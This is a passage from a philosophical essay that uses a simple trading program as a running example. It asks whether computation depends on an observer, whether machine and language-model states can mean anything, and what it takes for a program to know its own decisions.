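The gate computes AND under one grouping of its voltages and OR under the other, although the higher voltage stands for 1 in both. The groupings differ in which voltages count as the same symbol, and Searle had said that physics doesn't determine this.

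Shagrir also describes a gate that is an AND on both groupings. A row that alternates the two kinds of gate computes four ANDs under one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. He argues that enough of these gates could make a machine that runs two different programs of equal complexity at once. If running the right program were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds. Chalmers was untroubled by the idea that one piece of matter might have more than one mind, but Shagrir thinks it counts against the theory. One of the machine's two processes might then know something that the other did not.

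### What makes a gate an AND

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that functional properties, not the meanings of states, determine which computation is running, and that an explanation of the mechanism specifies these properties without mentioning meaning. On this mechanistic account, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of voltages under them is not, because the mechanism responds to some voltages in the same way. That seems a good answer for the gate with two levels, which responds to all high voltages in the same way whatever anyone calls them.

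Piccinini can appeal to what the three-level gate is connected to, such as a keyboard and a display, or sense receptors and muscle fibres in an animal. Shagrir replies that the connections may be just as ambiguous. If the output drives a robot arm that can stay still, move a little or move a lot, one can count moving a little as either moving or staying still.

The gate may simply compute a function with three values, from which both the AND and the OR follow. Shagrir agrees that it computes this function, but he thinks tying a mind only to the richest description of a system would be ad hoc, because people would then have no minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

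Mark Sprevak defends what he calls the received view, that nothing is a computation unless it has representational content. On this view, a gate is an AND or an OR partly because of what its voltages represent. Dewhurst points out that Sprevak requires only a link between a state and a content, not an intelligent agent to interpret it. Dewhurst still thinks that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should reject the received view.

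Shagrir also thinks that content determines which computation is running. His example, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, is a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. Its gate gives a low output only when both inputs are low. In one arrangement, high voltages represent pressure, so the gate detects pressure on either side and computes OR. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, so the same gate detects pressure on both sides and computes AND. Shagrir says that OR explains the arm's movements in the first arrangement and AND explains them in the second.

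In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a response to Shagrir's discussion of her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan answers that the wiring accounts for the difference. On her account, causal facts about which voltages reach the gate and what it does with them determine how it behaves. Once somebody has stated its behaviour under every voltage, she argues, meaning determines nothing further about the computation.

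Egan seems right that no prediction about the arm depends on whether we call the computation "AND" or "OR". Shagrir still has a point about explanation, since someone asking why the arm moved will want to know whether it took pressure on one side or both. But neither view needs an external interpreter. The sensors are wired as they are whether or not anyone is looking, and on Sprevak's minimal notion of content, the content may also exist without an observer. The dispute between Egan and Shagrir therefore supports Searle only if content always comes from people.

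### Labels, groups and grain

Reading every bit of the trading program with 0 and 1 swapped has the same effect as it does on the gate. Suppose the price, the limit and the number of shares are eight bits each, and every high voltage on the processor now means 0 and every low one means 1.

| | High voltage means 1 | High voltage means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 98 | 157 |
| Limit | 100 | 155 |
| Flag after step 2 | 1 | 0 |
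| What step 2 computes | Flag is 1 if the first number is smaller | Flag is 1 if the first number is not larger |
| Number sent down line 7 | 50 | 205 |
| Result at the exchange | 50 shares change hands | 50 shares change hands |

In the second description, "smaller" has become "not larger", much as AND became OR. This description is consistent, and an engineer could predict the whole run with it. The exchange still sells fifty shares, because its equipment responds to the voltages on the line, and those haven't changed. If someone rewired the line to swap the high and low voltages, the exchange would receive an order for 205 shares.

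Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use the contrast between relabelling a system and interfering with it to answer Lerchner and Searle. They distinguish three kinds of choice in describing a computation. The first is the choice of labels, such as calling a high voltage 1 or 0. The second is the choice of partition, which for them covers where the system ends, which of its states count as different and what counts as interfering with it. The third is the choice of grain, such as whether to describe single transistors or whole instructions.

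They concede that labels depend entirely on the observer. A label can't be wrong about the machine, because changing it leaves the predicted result of every experiment the same. But experiments can rule out a partition. Suppose somebody groups all voltages below 3 volts together, and the next transistor switches at 1 volt. Under that grouping, a change from 0.5 to 2 volts should make no difference, but it switches the transistor. They think the system's own dynamics can determine the grain once the partition is fixed. One proposal is to choose the level with the most effective information, which measures how much the system's next state depends on the state it is set to now. Observers who used the same partition and the same measure should in principle arrive at the same grain.

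Lerchner argued that picking out any physical state as a "readout" already involves a mapmaker's alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that he confuses naming a state with describing it by what it does when someone interferes with it. Lerchner's melody example shows that one series of voltages can have many labels, but not that a machine's responses to interference are equally open to interpretation.

This is a strong reply about labels, but Shagrir's three-level gate makes it less conclusive about partitions. Both of his groupings pass every test, because each correctly predicts what the gate will do in its own terms. Experiments can therefore refute some partitions and still leave more than one. Ma and Kanai admit that nothing inside a system selects its partition, and that different measures can select different grains. Their subject is consciousness, and they don't claim that any computation is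 enough for it.

Several correct partitions aren't a problem, though. Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same stuff is one deck or fifty-two cards, depending on what one is counting, and this doesn't make counting trivial. In a reply on the same page, Neal Anderson and Piccinini agree that one system can have several correct computational descriptions, but they insist that Putnam's rock is different because his groupings capture nothing about how the rock works. White similarly argues that although people choose to describe melting ice by temperature and pressure instead of by its molecules, the ice melts whether or not anyone has made that choice.

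In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston defends the part of Searle's argument he thinks is right. He says that, at the lowest level, someone must once have assigned 0 and 1 to states of the device, and either assignment would have worked. Because that assignment is a historical fact, a computer still computes when nobody is watching it, just as a banknote in a drawer is still money because a central bank once issued it. On this account, the trading process doesn't become a different process when a new interpreter arrives. Preston would still deny that computing is an intrinsic property of the machine. His denial seems right about the label "0" but doubtful about the way the circuits respond.

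### Egan, Kirchhoff and the calculator

Michael Kirchhoff gave a different argument against the idea that physical systems literally compute in *The Idealized Mind* (2025), a book mainly about neuroscience. A standard theory says that early vision finds the edges of objects by applying a mathematical function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which smooths an image and then picks out where brightness changes sharply. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that the function assumes noise-free input, infinite precision and an infinite domain. Neurons have none of these, so he thinks the brain doesn't literally compute the function, and that scientists who say it does have confused their model with the brain. By contrast, physicists use the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero, without believing that real gases have no such forces.

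Egan answers in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that a computational model describes a system's real causal organisation, and that an idealized description can still be approximately true. Every physical system is noisy, so if noise means that brains don't compute, then laptops don't compute either. She thinks an argument with that result proves too much.

Egan and Kirchhoff continued in the comments, using the example of a calculator that adds 53 and 47. On Egan's account, it adds because its states map onto numbers, and the states for 53 and 47 cause the state for 100. Kirchhoff pointed out that the calculator then adds only "under an interpretation", which he thought was too weak to show that it really adds. Egan asked what else adding could be for a physical system. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," she wrote. Kirchhoff replied that being interpretable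 as adding doesn't imply adding, but said he had no great stake in whether computers compute, since his concern was biology.

Kirchhoff's argument from idealization has less force against the trading program than against vision. Comparing two eight-bit numbers involves only 65,536 possible inputs and requires no infinite precision, and engineers design the circuit so that ordinary noise doesn't change the answer. Turing's "convenient fiction" that a switch is always on or off leaves out some physics, but it correctly predicts the program's order. Kirchhoff's point about interpretation does apply to the program, but Egan's question is a fair response to it, because Kirchhoff doesn't say what a calculator that really added would have that this one lacks.

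### What would settle it

An engineer can find out whether the trading program is running by interfering with the machine. If the program is running, the machine should send no order when the engineer changes the price to 103, and the flag should stay the same when the engineer changes R3 just before step 2. The processor passes these tests and the rock doesn't, which is enough to answer Putnam's theorem and Searle's example of the wall, though Searle was already willing to give up that example.

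No experiment will show whether the gate is "really" an AND or an OR. The choice matters here only if it changes what the machine knows, and by Halpern and Moses's definition it doesn't. Calling a high voltage 0 instead of 1 renames every local state but doesn't change which states are identical.

How an observer groups memory states can change what the observer says the process knows. An observer who counts an order record and a confirmed purchase record in position 202 as the same state will say that the process knows it ordered but never knows that it bought. If the program answers "Did you buy?" differently for the two records, this grouping misses a difference that affects the machine's behaviour. If no part of the program ever responds differently to them, the difference is useful only to a person who reads the memory, and the observer can ignore it without missing anything about the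 machine's behaviour.

Searle can still say that a state with the right causes and effects isn't a symbol until somebody treats it as one. But that claim would no longer change any prediction about the machine, and he would also need to argue that knowledge requires symbols in his sense. Endicott concluded that the main premises of Searle's case against machine symbols need more support, and later work on implementation hasn't provided it.

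The sceptical arguments depend to different degrees on the claim that the observer fixes which computation is running. Searle's second argument depends on it entirely. Lerchner's view that computation presupposes a mapmaker also depends on it, though he could give up that view and still hold that concepts come from experience. The Chinese room doesn't depend on it, because it assumes that a program is running. Tests of the processor can show that it compares 98 with 100 and acts on the result, but they can't show that the 98 is a price, because they would come out the same in the program for the boiler.

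## Can a program's states mean anything to the program itself?

Any test of the processor gives the same result whether the 98 at position 200 is a price or a temperature. The same can be true of much larger programs. Rapaport (2015) recounts in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* that Jerry Fodor and Georges Rey imagined one computer simulating the Six Day War and another playing chess, with every internal step the same in both machines. Nothing inside either computer determines whether its states represent tanks or bishops.

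The 98 may not even be a number. Rapaport describes a program, devised by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it prints 5, which is right in base 10. But in base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the answer is wrong for users who count in base 13. The philosopher Fred Dretske concluded that computers don't process numerical information at all. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he argued that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

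That standard is demanding because a state can carry information without anyone's help and still be of no use to the thing that contains it. A tree's rings record its age whether or not anybody counts them, but the tree doesn't use that information. Anyone who thinks the 98 means something to the trading program therefore has to show that its meaning comes from something other than the people who read it, and that this meaning affects what the program does.

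### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about, without a human having to interpret them. Harnad accepted Searle's Chinese room argument and thought the meanings of a computer's symbols were "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

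Stevan Harnad compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. A person with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next forever. A programmer could store a definition of "price" in a trading program, but the definition would only be more symbols.

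The trading program is already connected to the world by a cable to the stock exchange, but Harnad thought that picking out the things symbols refer to takes much more than such a connection. To tell two horses apart, he suggested, a person needs an internal copy of the shapes they cast on the retina. To recognise something as a horse, the person also needs a detector, usually a learned one, for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" can then be the name of whatever sets off the detector. Once enough words are tied to detectors in this way, the rest can be defined in terms of them, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone what a zebra is.

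Shares have no shape to recognise, so on this account a person must learn about them through words explained by other words, and eventually by things the person can see and handle. The trading program has no such basis for its states. It can't pick out prices from other things, because the exchange sorts them before sending the data.

### Dretske's dog

Dretske's test in "Machines and the Mental" (1985) is whether the meaning of a state helps explain what the machine does. His example is a dog trained to find marijuana. The dog can detect the drug, and some internal sign of it makes the dog respond, but Dretske thought the dog lacked the concepts needed to believe that marijuana was present. In a passage that Beckermann quotes, Dretske says that with dogs and machines "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation".

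The fixed trading rule fails this test, since step 2 would set the same flag for a boiler. But people may fail it too, because neurons also respond only to voltages. Dretske acknowledged this worry in a 1990 passage that opens *It Is What You Think*, where he says the prevailing wisdom among materialists is that the meaning of a physical event won't help explain its effects.

Dretske later changed what he was trying to explain. Voltages explain why the machine sent an order this morning, but not why it is arranged to send one when the number at position 200 is low. When an animal has learned to follow a smell, it may be arranged that way because the smell went with food. What its internal state indicates is then part of the reason that state now controls its legs. In a thesis on Dretske's theory, Richardson defends it against Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that it is circular and Stephen Stich's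 charge that it is vague. By this later standard, the trained dog seems to have a stronger case than Dretske allowed in 1985.

The fixed rule still does badly. A low number at position 200 triggers an order because a programmer knew that the cable carried prices. The meaning of the 98 helps explain this arrangement only because the programmer understood it.

### Causes and histories

The simplest proposal is that meaning comes from causation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and position 200 carries information about the price because the price causes the value stored there. But causal connections are everywhere, and they can't by themselves explain how a state could be mistaken. If the line freezes at 98 while the price rises to 105, position 200 still corresponds perfectly to the signal on the frozen line. Calling the stored value wrong requires a reason why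 it ought to correspond to the price instead.

Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, explain what a state means by its history. On this view, a state has the function of carrying certain information if evolution or learning kept it because it carried that information, and it is in error when it fails to do so. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because detecting edges was useful. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, even if nobody studies that brain.

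Human artefacts have functions too, but people assign them. Dennett (1988) uses this fact to argue against original meaning in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. He describes a "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A genuine quarter puts it into a state he calls Q, and so does a good enough fake coin. Q means "quarter", and the fake coin causes a mistake, only because the designers and owners wanted the device to detect quarters.

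Dennett then moves the two-bitser to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. In Panama, the device goes into the same physical state as before, but now an American quarter counts as the slug. Dennett agrees with Millikan that what the state means on the device's first day there depends on why it was brought. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the state means that a quarter-balboa has arrived. If the device came by accident, its first response means nothing.

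Fodor, Searle and Dretske could all accept this about a coin detector, but they would not accept Dennett's next step, which is to treat people the same way. He imagines a man called Jones who unknowingly travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When Jones sees one, he may wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse. Believers in original meaning think there must be a fact about what Jones's state really means, however hard it is to find. Dennett thinks Jones is a more complicated coin detector, and that there is no deeper fact beyond the history and use of his internal states.

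Dennett supports this with a story about someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not have foreseen, but all its goals come from the builder's wish to survive. Dennett compares people to the robot, since natural selection shaped them in ways that helped their genes survive. He thinks that if the origin of the robot's goals rules out real meaning in the robot, the same reasoning applies to people.

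A fair reply is that the two-bitser gets its meaning from an owner who knows what a quarter is, whereas natural selection involves no mind that could supply meaning. Human meaning can therefore depend on history without coming from an earlier mind. This reply preserves original meaning in people, but it weakens the observer view, because a machine might also get its meaning from that kind of history.

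### The interpreter inside

A state also gets meaning from what the system does with it. Searle's external interpreter is a person who reads the 98 as a price. Newell remarked that the interpreter of a data structure is the whole active system that uses it. In the trading program, this internal interpreter consists of the processes that load the 98, compare it with 100 and multiply it by 50, and nothing inside the program has to understand the number first.

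William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, takes this approach furthest. His article "Semantics as Syntax", in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), rejects Searle's premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Rapaport defines syntax broadly as the study of the relations among the marks in one system, and semantics as the study of the relations between two systems, the marks and what they stand for. But the things the marks stand for also have properties and relations, so they have a syntax too. If the two systems are combined, the relations between them become relations within a single system, and so count as syntax. Rapaport thinks this happens in a mind because perception supplies internal states that stand for the world, and understanding a word consists in linking it to those states.

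His first lesson with a spreadsheet, which he describes in the 2015 article, illustrates the idea. A teaching assistant told him to type a number into one cell, another number into a second, and a formula into a third. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding, and when she told him, he asked why she hadn't said so before. On his theory, her explanation connected the cells to everything he already knew about addition.

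Rapaport's theory, like Sartwell's account of belief, explains why a richly connected state matters more than an isolated one. The theory has more trouble with the two computers in Fodor and Rey's example. Their internal relations are identical, so if meaning consisted only of those relations, the war program and the chess program would mean the same thing. Rapaport himself quotes Newell's 1980 line, "Any machine is a prisoner of its input and output domains." A state can matter to a program because of how the program uses it, but it can be about shares only if something outside the program makes it so.

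### Three traders

The program with a fixed rule is the easiest case for a sceptic. Suppose a second program starts with the same limit of 100 but sells its shares after ten days, then lowers the limit by 1 if it lost money or raises it by 1 if it made a profit. It buys fifty shares at 98, sells them at 95, loses 150 and lowers the limit to 99. After a year, the limit has settled near 91. The third trader is an agent built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It reads the price from the same feed, along with some news about the company, then decides whether to place an order.

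| | Fixed rule | Adjusting rule | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link to the price | Through the feed | Through the feed | Through the feed, and through text about prices |
| History | A programmer chose the limit | Profits and losses changed the limit | Training shaped its internal states, but not on this share |
| Use of the price | Two conditions and a subtraction | The same, and calculating the profit or loss | Many uses, including comparing and explaining |
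| Dretske's test | Fails | Passes in a small way | Depends on what training rewarded |

The adjusting program stopped buying at 98 because purchases at similar prices had lost money. This explanation depends on prices and not on anyone's opinion of the share, since the programmer may still believe that 100 was right. The number at position 200 controls the orders as it now does partly because of what it indicated during the year. People did choose profit as what the program would learn from, and they laid the cable. But parents and teachers also choose much of what a child learns from, and that doesn't make the child's thoughts theirs.

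This gives the program's states only limited meaning. Its history fits the interpretations "the price is below 91" and "buying now will pay" about equally well, and nothing in the program distinguishes them. A boiler controller that happened to receive the same numbers all year would be in the same internal state, but its history would make that state about water. The program could not discover which of the two it was. Jones can't tell a horse from a schmorse either, so this limitation alone doesn't show that the program's states have no meaning.

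### What a language model's vectors are about

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and learns to predict the next token. Since it learns from text, it seems to be in the position of Harnad's student with the Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this point with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages of two castaways, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It has encountered the things they write about, such as coconuts, only as patterns of signals.

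Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's states can nevertheless be about the world. They separate five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect words to sensory images, to other words, to a database, or to the understanding that two speakers share. Each of these links one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how any of them is about the world. They conclude that only the fifth, referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, would solve Harnad's problem. Following teleosemantics, they require a state to carry information about the thing and to have been selected for carrying it. Florin Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that solving Harnad's problem takes referential grounding, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

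For the first requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because a chain of speakers and writers connects them to people who have handled it. A language model can be another link in that chain. The text it learns from also reflects the structure of the world. They describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the codes that screens use to display those colours. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour names. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't rest their case on such results, because a matching structure is too easy to find, and their caution seems wise given Putnam's example of the rock.

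The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model trained only to predict text is scored only on how well it predicts the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can meet it. People rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and training strengthens the internal states that lead to better rankings. Some states then persist because they helped the model represent the world correctly, and when such a state leads to a false answer, it misrepresents the world. In their 2026 summary of the published paper, they add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in some cases. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board. Researchers have found such states and shown that they affect the model's output.

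The argument is weakest in its reliance on people to rank answers. They reward answers they believe, so they will reward a mistake they all share along with the truths, and a state may survive because it tracks their opinions. The adjusting trader doesn't have this problem, because its losses don't depend on anyone's opinion. The argument would be stronger if the program were trained on results that people can't simply declare to be right.

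Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the summary, objected that an ordinary industrial controller also has internal states selected for guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept that even a device this simple has states with meaning, because they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Their conclusion is therefore more modest than it first sounds, since it concerns what a model's states are about and leaves open whether those states mean anything to the model.

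In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) argued that a language model's words are grounded for its users but not for the model. Blind people learn about colour from what others tell them, but they connect what they hear to their own experience of other things. Harnad and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words were enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but those words must be grounded directly in an ability to recognise and handle the things they name. He wrote that a robot with this ability "would have a shot at" grounding them.

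Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory links are irrelevant. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the recordings. The model would richly connect words with sights and movements, but it would still only be predicting recordings. This argument works well against the idea that images ground words, but less well against Harnad's reply, because a model of recordings, like a model of text, can't pick up an apple.

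Others accept that meaning depends on people and ask how much this matters. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats any reference in language models as inherited from human practice, but points out that training can turn what the models inherit into stable internal structures that researchers can detect and alter. On this view, the meaning of 98 could come from people and still play a part in the agent's decision to buy.

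### Sensors and motors

Lerchner replies that the robot proposal commits what he calls the transduction fallacy. Bishop and Nasuto set out the argument in three stages. First, sensors turn heat, light or pressure into voltages, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into digital states. Second, the program works on those states. Third, motors turn the results back into physical force. The program takes part only in the second stage, where it multiplies numbers, so it is as cut off from the world as the man in the Chinese room.

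As stated, the argument would also imply that brains are cut off from the world, since light stops at the retina and the rest of the brain receives electrical and chemical signals. Lerchner needs a difference between the robot and the brain, and the best candidate is that a person calibrated the robot's converter while nobody calibrated the eye. That answer returns to his claim that computation needs a mapmaker, and it applies less well to a robot that learns to correct its own sensors by reaching for things and missing them. In any case, Lerchner is arguing against the belief that such a system could have experiences, and a program's states could be about the objects in front of it even if it had no experiences.

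### Having something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto think that robots lack something more basic than a good connection to the world: a body that constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive. Having such a body gives an animal's states a significance that no designer assigned. Hunger, for example, matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat. They call a machine without this organisation a "tin-can robot", and they think that nothing that happens to it matters to it, however good its sensors are.

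Adding living tissue isn't enough. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. The robot showed no sign of understanding or of acting independently. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the lack of a whole living body, though a dish of neurons might lack understanding for many other reasons. They accept that something non-biological could in principle have the right organisation, provided that it really produced and maintained itself.

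To explain meaning in terms of survival, they use the philosopher Mark Bickhard's proposal that a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system maintain itself, and incorrect if it doesn't. The organism then has its own standard of correctness, which doesn't depend on an observer. But it seems to be the wrong standard. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator. False alarms may keep a rabbit alive, but they are still false. Similarly, a woman's belief that a railway share costs 98 is true or false whether or not buying the share does her any good.

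Survival could still explain why anything matters to a creature, even if it doesn't explain what each belief is about. The adjusting trader could be given a sort of stake in its survival if it paid for its own server out of its profits and stopped running when the account was empty. Bishop and Nasuto would object that the program still doesn't make or repair its own parts. They may be right that it doesn't care about stopping, but they then need to explain why making its own parts, and not just depending on the results of its decisions, allows a system to find meaning in the numbers it uses.

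### What each side still has to show

If history and use don't make Jones's thought about horses his own, sceptics who follow Searle have to say what does, and why no machine could have it. Saying that Jones is conscious isn't enough without a reason to think that reference requires consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto propose something specific, metabolism, but they still have to explain how it is connected to the truth of beliefs that have nothing to do with staying alive.

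Defenders of machine meaning have to show that a particular state in a particular machine tracks the price and acquired its role because it does. This is easy for the adjusting trader, since its whole history would fit in a small file. For a language model agent, someone would have to find the internal state, change it, and see whether the agent's orders and calculations change together as they would if the price had changed. They would also have to find out what kept that state in place during training. Talking to the agent is unlikely to replace this work, because both sides already agree that it is skilled with words.

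Even if the price meant something to the program, that would not show that the record of its decision to order does. A programmer put the order record in position 202, just as a programmer chose the first limit. The record would more plausibly mean "I have ordered" to the program if the program had once bought the same shares twice by mistake, lost money, and learned to check the record before buying again.

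## What counts as knowing one's own decision

A program that checks position 202 before it orders again uses a record of its own order. Whether it also knows what it decided depends on how much such knowledge requires. Deciding requires much less, since a driver on a familiar road can brake for a bend and not remember it a minute later. Similarly, the original eleven steps selected a purchase while overwriting most of the evidence.

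People who disagree about whether machines know their own decisions often have different standards for knowing in mind. Five are common, ordered here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it requires | In the trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Something that outlasts the decision and would differ if the decision had differed | A line in a log file |
| Accurate report | A true statement of the decision | A printed sentence that matches the order |
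| Report with the right cause | The state that the report describes helps to produce the report | A sentence built from the stored limit |
| Privileged access | A way of finding out that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks | Reading the limit from memory, if the outsider sees only orders |
| Conscious awareness | An experience of having decided | Nothing that anyone has found |

### A log file and its limits

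Real trading software usually keeps a log. After each run, the program could add a line like this to a file:

```
10:32:07  price 98  limit 100  cash 6000  BUY 50
```

An auditor can read the line a week later and learn what the program did and at what price. But the program never reads the file, so deleting it overnight would not change how the program trades the next morning.

A report needs more than this, and the program's fixed sentence could go out of date. The programmer can easily fix that by storing the limit in position 203 and having the program read it from there for both the comparison and the printed sentence. If someone changes the limit to 99, the rule and the stated reason change together.

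The report can still be wrong. Suppose an engineer adds a temporary rule that forces an order every Friday, whatever the price. On a Friday when the price is 98, the program orders because of that rule, then prints that it ordered because the price was below 100. The limit of 100 is in memory and caused the printed sentence, but it didn't cause the order. A report of a reason has to come from the state that produced the decision, not just from one that might have produced it.

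Whether a program has privileged access to its own decisions depends on which outsider it is compared with. A broker who sees the program place an order at 98 and none at 103 can infer only that its limit is somewhere from 99 to 103, while the program can load the exact number in one instruction. An engineer with a tool for viewing memory can read the number just as easily.

### Anscombe's shopper

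All this treats a decision and knowledge of it as separate, with the knowledge coming afterwards. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people's knowledge of what they are doing doesn't work this way. She held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that she also meant without inferring it. One of her examples, which Newstead discusses in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (2009), is a man sawing a plank. If someone asks why he is sawing it and he answers that he didn't know he was, he wasn't sawing it intentionally.

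Anscombe also imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists might be identical. But as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective has to change his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Anscombe said that the shopper's mistake is one of performance, not judgement.

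A teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what it will be before writing it. Newstead points out that signals from the muscles take some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, so they would arrive too late to explain this. People have this kind of knowledge at some levels of description and not others. Someone raising an arm knows that the arm is going up but not which muscles are contracting. So if Anscombe is right, a process could know that it was buying shares without knowing any of the instructions that carried out the purchase.

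Anscombe's view has well-known difficulties. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that he knows he is in the course of making ten copies, which can be true even if he fails. Paul Grice objected that if deciding to do something were enough to justify believing one will do it, decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Grice thought that people know what they intend and infer the rest from what they know about their abilities. His account seems right for next year's plans, but less so for the teacher at the board, who doesn't seem to be inferring anything.

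The log is a detective's list, but the trading program could also have a shopper's list. Suppose it writes 50 in position 204 before it orders, and later steps order the number of shares stored there. If the exchange supplies only 40, the program orders ten more and leaves the stored number unchanged. The number then guides the purchase and is the standard the purchase has to meet. Newstead considers an account, foreign to Anscombe's own approach, on which people know what they are going to do if they have an intention that reliably leads to the act and are aware of having it. The number in position 204 works somewhat like a reliable intention. But so far the program only uses the number to carry out the purchase, not to work out anything about itself.

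### Observable and not merely obeyable

McCarthy did not credit his thermostat with beliefs about its own beliefs. He later asked what a robot would need to know about itself. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) treats a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997) requires, among other things, that the robot can form sentences about its own goals. Keeping a stack of goals to carry out is not enough, he wrote, "unless the stack is observable and not merely obeyable".

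Position 204 would likewise become observable in McCarthy's sense if another part of the program could read it and conclude, for example, that 4,900 of the cash was already committed and that other offers at that price no longer mattered. McCarthy also wanted a robot to keep a journal of its actions and past beliefs, and a pedigree for each belief so that it could answer "Why do I believe p?" The trading log would be such a journal only if the program consulted it. In a 2002 revision of the 1995 paper, McCarthy wrote that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist.

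Part of it did exist in 3-Lisp, a descendant of McCarthy's Lisp that the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had built. In most languages, a program can examine its data but not the state of the software running it. A 3-Lisp program can examine both, as Smith (1982) explains in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*. It calls a special procedure that runs at the level of the software running the program. This procedure receives the piece of program that was about to run, the environment (what each name currently stands for) and the continuation (what remains to be done with the result). It can change any of these before the program resumes.

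If the trading program were written in 3-Lisp and called such a procedure just before its last line, the procedure would receive "buy(50)", a price of 98, cash of 1,100, and a continuation showing that nothing else remained to be done. It could cancel the order or reduce it to 20 shares. It would not receive the result of the price test, because a continuation covers only the steps still to come. To record the reason for the order, the program would have to call the procedure earlier, during the test.

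Smith insisted that a system's description of itself must be causally connected to what it describes. He gave the example of a canoeist who falls into a river, realises that leaning downstream would have helped, and then makes the same mistake again. Any general-purpose computer can contain a complete model of itself, but the model may likewise have no effect on what the computer does. In 3-Lisp, changing a program's description of itself changes what the program does next. Smith thought this was possible only because he had built the connection into the core of the language.

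A 3-Lisp program therefore has better access to its own workings than a person has to theirs, but the access is to the wrong kind of fact. Smith and des Rivières (1983) admit in the *3-LISP Reference Manual* that a program that inspects itself gets no account of what it was trying to do. It can identify its general method only by sifting through trivial details of spelling and form. It also sees itself as it was a moment earlier, because it has to step back to look.

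Smith didn't think the program understood any of this. He held that the symbols in existing computers had only derived meaning, and he described the systems he could build as "causally original but semantically derivative". So a program can meet the causal standard, but that doesn't settle the dispute with Searle.

### How people do

Psychologists have tested people against some of the same standards. In a study from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could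 have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about the cause, or perhaps only part of it. One of them might have been right that the last pair seemed softer and wrong only about why it did, just as the trading program could report its limit correctly without any record of why the programmer chose 100. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by looking up the actual cause. They supported this with studies in which outsiders, given only a description of the situation, guessed much the same causes that the participants gave. Such reports can still be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

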